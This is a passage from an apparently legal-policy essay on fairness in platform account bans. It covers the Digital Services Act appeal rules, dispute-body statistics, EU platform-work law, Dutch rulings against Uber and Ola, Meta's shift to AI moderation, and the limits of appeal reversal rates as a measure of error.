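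Permanent bans justify most criminal-style guarantees. The person often cannot repair the loss, the accusation may be shameful, and the facts are frequently in dispute. The Court required a public hearing in *Grande Stevens* for much the same reasons. Present law does not go that far for private companies, which need not prove a breach as a prosecutor would. The Oversight Board's call for real appeals with human reviewers supports part of the proposal, but the Board cannot make it law. The case for a human decision before the ban is particularly strong because a few days' delay does the company almost no harm if it has already blocked new posts.

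A public authority that imposed such a ban as a punishment would have to offer access to a court with full jurisdiction and provide the other listed safeguards, though a court might let it relax the form of the hearing. A written procedure could be enough for a ban over spam. *Jussila* offers little support for relaxing the hearing when the accusation is fraud or child abuse, because the Court relied there on the small sum and the absence of any doubt about credibility.

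A flag shared with other companies can do more damage than a ban, even though the person may still have every account on the day it goes out. The company that made the flag has examined some evidence, but the next one may see only the word "fraud". If it refuses the person, a third company may take that refusal as confirmation. No rule against double punishment applies between private companies, but each could borrow the most important factor from *A and B* and consider what the person has already lost over the same incident.

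Data protection law already gives flagged people some protection, as does the stricter standard of proof that courts apply in the Netherlands. A right to answer before a flag is shared is mostly a proposal, and it cannot be absolute. A bank that warned a suspected money launderer would defeat the purpose of reporting them, and a platform that learns of a planned attack should call the police immediately. In those cases, the bank or platform should tell the person about the flag once doing so can no longer cause harm.

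A platform that reports someone to the police should send the original evidence with the score, state how often such flags prove wrong, and mark the report as a suspicion. If the police clear the person, they should tell the platform, because they may be the only ones who investigate the accusation, and the account is often still closed when they finish.

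## What do digital laws and platforms already provide?

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, requires private platforms to give users some of these safeguards. The Act covers services that store or publish what people post. Users can ask for reasons and complain whether the platform meant to punish them or to protect others. The strictest duties fall on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, such as Facebook and TikTok, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's guide for litigators, *Legal Pathways for Platform Accountability in Europe*.

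### From the notice to the dispute body

Article 17 of the Act requires a service to send a statement of reasons when it removes a post, stops a payment or disables an account because of something the user provided. The service must send it by the day the restriction takes effect. The statement must set out the facts the service relied on, name the law or contract term, and explain why the content breaches it. It must also disclose whether software detected the content or helped to decide, and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

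Services don't have to give a statement of reasons when they act against deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. This exception makes sense for real spammers, but a company that mistakes someone for a spammer will also believe it owes them no explanation.

Under Article 20, the user can appeal by complaining to the platform electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives it good enough grounds, and must send a reasoned answer either way. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This rule covers only complaints, so under the Act software may still disable the account on its own, although Article 22 of the GDPR may separately restrict that. Small companies are exempt from the complaint procedure and the two steps that follow.

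Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, the platform has to cooperate in good faith, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. The user can also go to court at any stage.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must assess each case individually, considering how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. A simple strike counter would not meet this requirement, because it treats someone with five illegal posts out of six the same as someone with five out of 10,000.

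Article 23 is the fairest of these rules for a user facing a ban, but it probably applies to very few such users. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Article 23 doesn't require a warning before a ban for breaking those terms. Article 14(4) still requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately, but it leaves them to work out what is proportionate.

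### How much of a defendant's protection is this?

The Act reproduces some criminal-limb guarantees fairly closely and leaves out others altogether:

| Guarantee for a defendant | Nearest equivalent in the Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed notice of the accusation | Statement of reasons | A right to see the underlying evidence |
| Time to prepare a defence | Six months to complain | A chance to answer before the sanction |
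| Legal help, free if necessary | A non-profit organisation may act for the user | Public funding |
| Independent tribunal | Certified dispute body, or a court | A quick decision that binds the platform |
| Presumption of innocence | None | A rule that the platform must prove the breach |
| Questioning witnesses | None | Any way to question whoever reported the user |

Notice is the guarantee that the Act comes closest to providing. A statement that followed Article 17 properly would have told Dunnagan much more than Google did, though it is uncertain whether the article covers an accusation about networks of accounts. The most serious omission is probably the burden of proof. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a decision when the complaint contains sufficient grounds, so in practice the user has to supply them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, nothing in the Act requires the platform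 to reopen the account.

The sanction still comes first, as in ordinary automated enforcement, and the account can stay closed throughout the complaint and the dispute. German contract law protects users better on this point, because the Federal Court of Justice requires platforms to warn users before blocking their accounts.

The Act does offer users two things that a defendant would not usually have. They can complain to the national regulator that a platform is ignoring its duties, and they can seek compensation for the resulting damage. The Digital Freedom Fund reports that most complaints to regulators were still pending when it wrote its guide, though some companies had changed their behaviour as soon as someone complained. To get compensation, users have to show that the breach of the Act caused their loss, which would be difficult for someone who was rightly banned but not given proper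 reasons.

### Winning a dispute without getting the account back

The certified dispute bodies are the newest part of the system. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, has published the largest set of figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and accepted about 12,400. The centre asks the platform for the content, compares it with the platform's own rules, and considers human rights where those rules leave room for exceptions.

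Platforms often don't send the centre the disputed content. If they don't send it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. The problem was worst for disabled accounts, where the centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but could review the content in fewer than 150. MyJoyOnline reported that Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the content, or sent the short biography from the user's profile instead.

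A default decision resembles an acquittal for lack of evidence, because the user wins when the platform produces none. But unlike an acquitted defendant, who goes free, the user may still have no account. The centre gets no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions, and it hears from frustrated users every week.

The rules may even give platforms a reason to withhold evidence. A platform that sends the evidence risks a reasoned finding that it was wrong. If it sends nothing, it is certain to lose, but it only has to pay the fees and can leave the account closed. A regulator could change this by treating an unexplained failure to send evidence as a breach of the duty to cooperate in good faith. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are now discussing common standards.

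The procedure can work well when the centre does receive the evidence. A Romanian user challenged a TikTok ban for hate speech. The centre received the post, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and cancel the strike. TikTok did so. In a Dutch case, the centre looked at a post praising someone for throwing a brick into a person's home and upheld the ban.

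Two limits on the centre's work matter for the most harmful accusations. It doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so a parent falsely accused of sharing abuse images, or someone whose account was hijacked, has to go elsewhere. When an account has been disabled, the centre also asks only for the last post that led to the ban. That works for an immediate ban, but if the ban followed a series of strikes, the earlier ones could all be wrong without anyone checking them.

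Another dispute body ruled in favor of a YouTube channel about card tournaments, according to *Two Bans, a Channel and DSA* (2026) by LexSofia, the Bulgarian law firm that represented the channel. YouTube had blocked the channel twice for "harmful or dangerous content" and rejected the owner's appeals without giving reasons. Google first objected that the owner did not live in the EU, citing "account-level signals" that it apparently did not explain. The body rejected this objection because the lawyer, the registration address and the internet connection were all in Bulgaria.

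On the merits, the body found no evidence of harmful content in the file and called the ban manifestly disproportionate. It thought YouTube should have notified the owner, allowed time to correct the problem and, if necessary, removed individual videos. The decision put the burden of proof on the company without relying on a presumption of innocence, because an accusation without evidence could not justify so severe a measure. Courts could reach the same result under Article 14(4) without treating a ban as criminal.

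### Drivers dismissed for alleged fraud

Platform workers have more to lose than most users, and EU law now protects them more strongly. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers, including the self-employed. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible.

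The directive requires a human decision before the sanction, which goes further than both the Digital Services Act and Article 6, which doesn't require a person to take the first decision. The directive also lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, which helps with the problem the Appeals Centre has faced. But the company is still both accuser and first judge. It doesn't have to hear the worker before closing the account, and the directive has no general rule that the company must prove fraud.

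Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not normally give workers rights they can enforce directly against a private company, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline still depends on existing national law and the GDPR.

Drivers had already used the GDPR with some success. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and argued that these were human decisions because a specialist team had reviewed them. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Article 22 therefore applied, and the drivers were entitled to an explanation of how the decisions were made.

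Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all meaningful information from the drivers. In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain things such as the fraud probability score it gave drivers. Later in 2023, another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying properly.

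The rulings gave the drivers what a defendant gets at the start of a case, but did not decide whether they had committed fraud. The rulings are useful beyond transport because any company can appoint an employee to approve what its software proposes. The same test could help regulators decide whether a platform's answer to a complaint meets Article 20, which requires qualified staff but doesn't specify how much of the work they must do.

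### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta has moved much of its moderation to AI during 2026, which raises the pressing question of how much human involvement remains. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. In one early test, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and cut the error rate by more than 60 per cent. Meta said people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

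In June, AI models were already handling roughly half of the review requests once handled by people, and Meta was aiming for 90 per cent or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, takes these figures from the *Financial Times*, which also reported that some employees thought the company was moving too fast with too little oversight.

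On 21 July, *The New York Times* published an account of several users who complained of wrongful bans. Constantin retells the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates the Juneteenth holiday in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

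Hanson lives in the EU, so Article 20 applies to her case. Constantin describes her appeal as automated. If no qualified person supervised it, Meta breached Article 20. Article 20 also requires platforms to tell users about the dispute bodies, so telling her only that no further review was possible would not comply.

Canada has no equivalent of Article 20, so Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who lost her Facebook profile in September, could not use such a rule to demand a person. In *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026), she told The Canadian Press that Meta had also shut down two of her Instagram accounts, one of them devoted to her dog, and that she had been able to talk only to chatbots. Some reports say she appealed and Meta quickly closed the appeal, but TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* says the company's AI closed her case without letting her appeal.

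Meta said in July that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. Its spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts that the *Times* asked about. Those cases are therefore weak evidence against the new tools. They are better evidence of a problem with appeals, because the users could not get anyone to correct the mistakes, whichever tool made them.

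A lower error rate doesn't guarantee that fewer people are wronged. If reviewers make 50,000 mistakes in a million cases, software with a 13 per cent lower error rate would make 43,500. But if automation is so cheap that the company handles 15 per cent more cases, the total returns to about 50,000. These mistakes may also be harder to correct on appeal, because a second model may misread the post the same way the first did.

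The errors can also have little to do with content. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition for about 90 minutes during a national day of protest in the United States. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day its communications chief wrote that the company's security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted against the account. Nobody had accused the organisers of posting anything forbidden. The episode shows that a measure directed at an AI tool can penalise an account holder, and that a platform's first explanation can be very different from its later one.

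Meta can provide quick human review when the stakes are high enough. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court in October that Meta was restricting him in favour of his opponent. Meta denied this and blamed technical errors. The 17 measures it described to the court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could hardly do that for every user, but Hanson waited a week for a refusal. A fixed deadline longer than two hours would be realistic for a business account with a million followers.

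### What can reversal rates show about error?

According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them, almost 50 million. Other services report similar rates. For example, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42 per cent of appeals by EU users in the second half of 2025, or 47 per cent excluding duplicates.

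It is tempting to conclude that platforms are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Two invented platforms show why that doesn't follow. Each bans 100,000 people, and each reverses 30 per cent of the bans that users appeal:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 9,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly banned users | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| Appeals by rightly banned users | 9,100 | 6,000 |
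| Bans reversed, all of them wrongful | 4,050 | 3,000 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 4,950 | 37,000 |

Platform B makes more than four times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate looks the same because few of its innocent users appeal. They may not have seen the notice, or the appeal procedure may not work. In January 2026, a researcher told the Oversight Board that interviewees often found that Meta's appeal button did nothing or opened a blank page. Others uploaded identity documents that Meta rejected, a particular problem for transgender users and sex workers whose documents did not match their profiles. If a platform repaired its appeal button, its reversal rate might rise even though it made no more mistakes than before.

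A reversal rate also depends on who reviews the appeal. A lenient reviewer may restore the accounts of users who broke the rules, and a strict or careless one may uphold bans on innocent users. If the same software makes both the original decision and the appeal decision, a low reversal rate may show only that its decisions are consistent, not that they are correct.

The figures from dispute bodies need similar care. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it saw the content. Most of these cases came from people who wanted the platform to remove someone else's post, and the centre overturned 63 per cent of those decisions. The figure was 52 per cent for users whose own posts the platform had removed and 35 per cent for disabled accounts. The sample for disabled accounts had fewer than 150 cases and depended on which files the platforms chose to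 send. Platforms would presumably find it easiest to send the clearest cases, so the true share of wrongful bans among the 5,000 disputes could well be higher. The disputes are also a tiny selection. About 10,000 of the accepted ones concerned Facebook and Instagram, which had 264 million and 297 million active users in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today.

Reversal rates are still useful. The 50 million reversals give a rough minimum for the number of decisions that platforms were unwilling to defend once somebody objected. A sudden change in one platform's rate can reveal a fault, and large differences between its reversal rates under different rules can show which rules its systems apply badly. At the Appeals Centre, for instance, platforms lost 65 per cent of disputes about removals under their rules on restricted goods, but 48 per cent of those about nudity.

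A better way to measure error is to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Meta now publishes a similar measure, called enforcement precision, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines as the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average of around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram for the first half of 2026.

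About one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also presented the result as fewer than one wrongful removal per 1,000 posts that people produce. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all posts. Similarly, a classifier can be right about 99.5 per cent of accounts and wrong about most of those it flags. The first figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed, because it estimates how likely the removal was to be a mistake.

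Under the formula for setting a threshold, 91 per cent certainty is just enough if punishing an innocent user is ten times as bad as missing a violator. But Meta's precision figure is an average, and some removals are almost certainly correct, so certainty about the doubtful ones must be well below 91 per cent. That may be tolerable for posts that a platform can restore within the hour. The figure covers only content, so it doesn't show how often Meta wrongly disables accounts.

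An average can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025. The quarterly figure would understate how likely users were to lose a post or an account by mistake during that period.

Platforms act against so many accounts that even very accurate enforcement would lock out many people. Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code on disinformation that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Most of these surely had no genuine owner who could appeal, so any ratio of appeals to bans is nearly meaningless. But if only one in 10,000 of the fourth-quarter accounts was genuine, 110,000 people lost theirs in three months.

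AI companies face the same difficulty with their own bans. Anthropic, for example, publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it overturns. Many companies disclose less, but a low number of overturned bans could result from accurate detection, strict reviewers, or users who gave up and switched to a competitor. To find out which, the company would have to take a random sample of bans, ask the affected users for their side, and have someone outside the enforcement team decide each case again.
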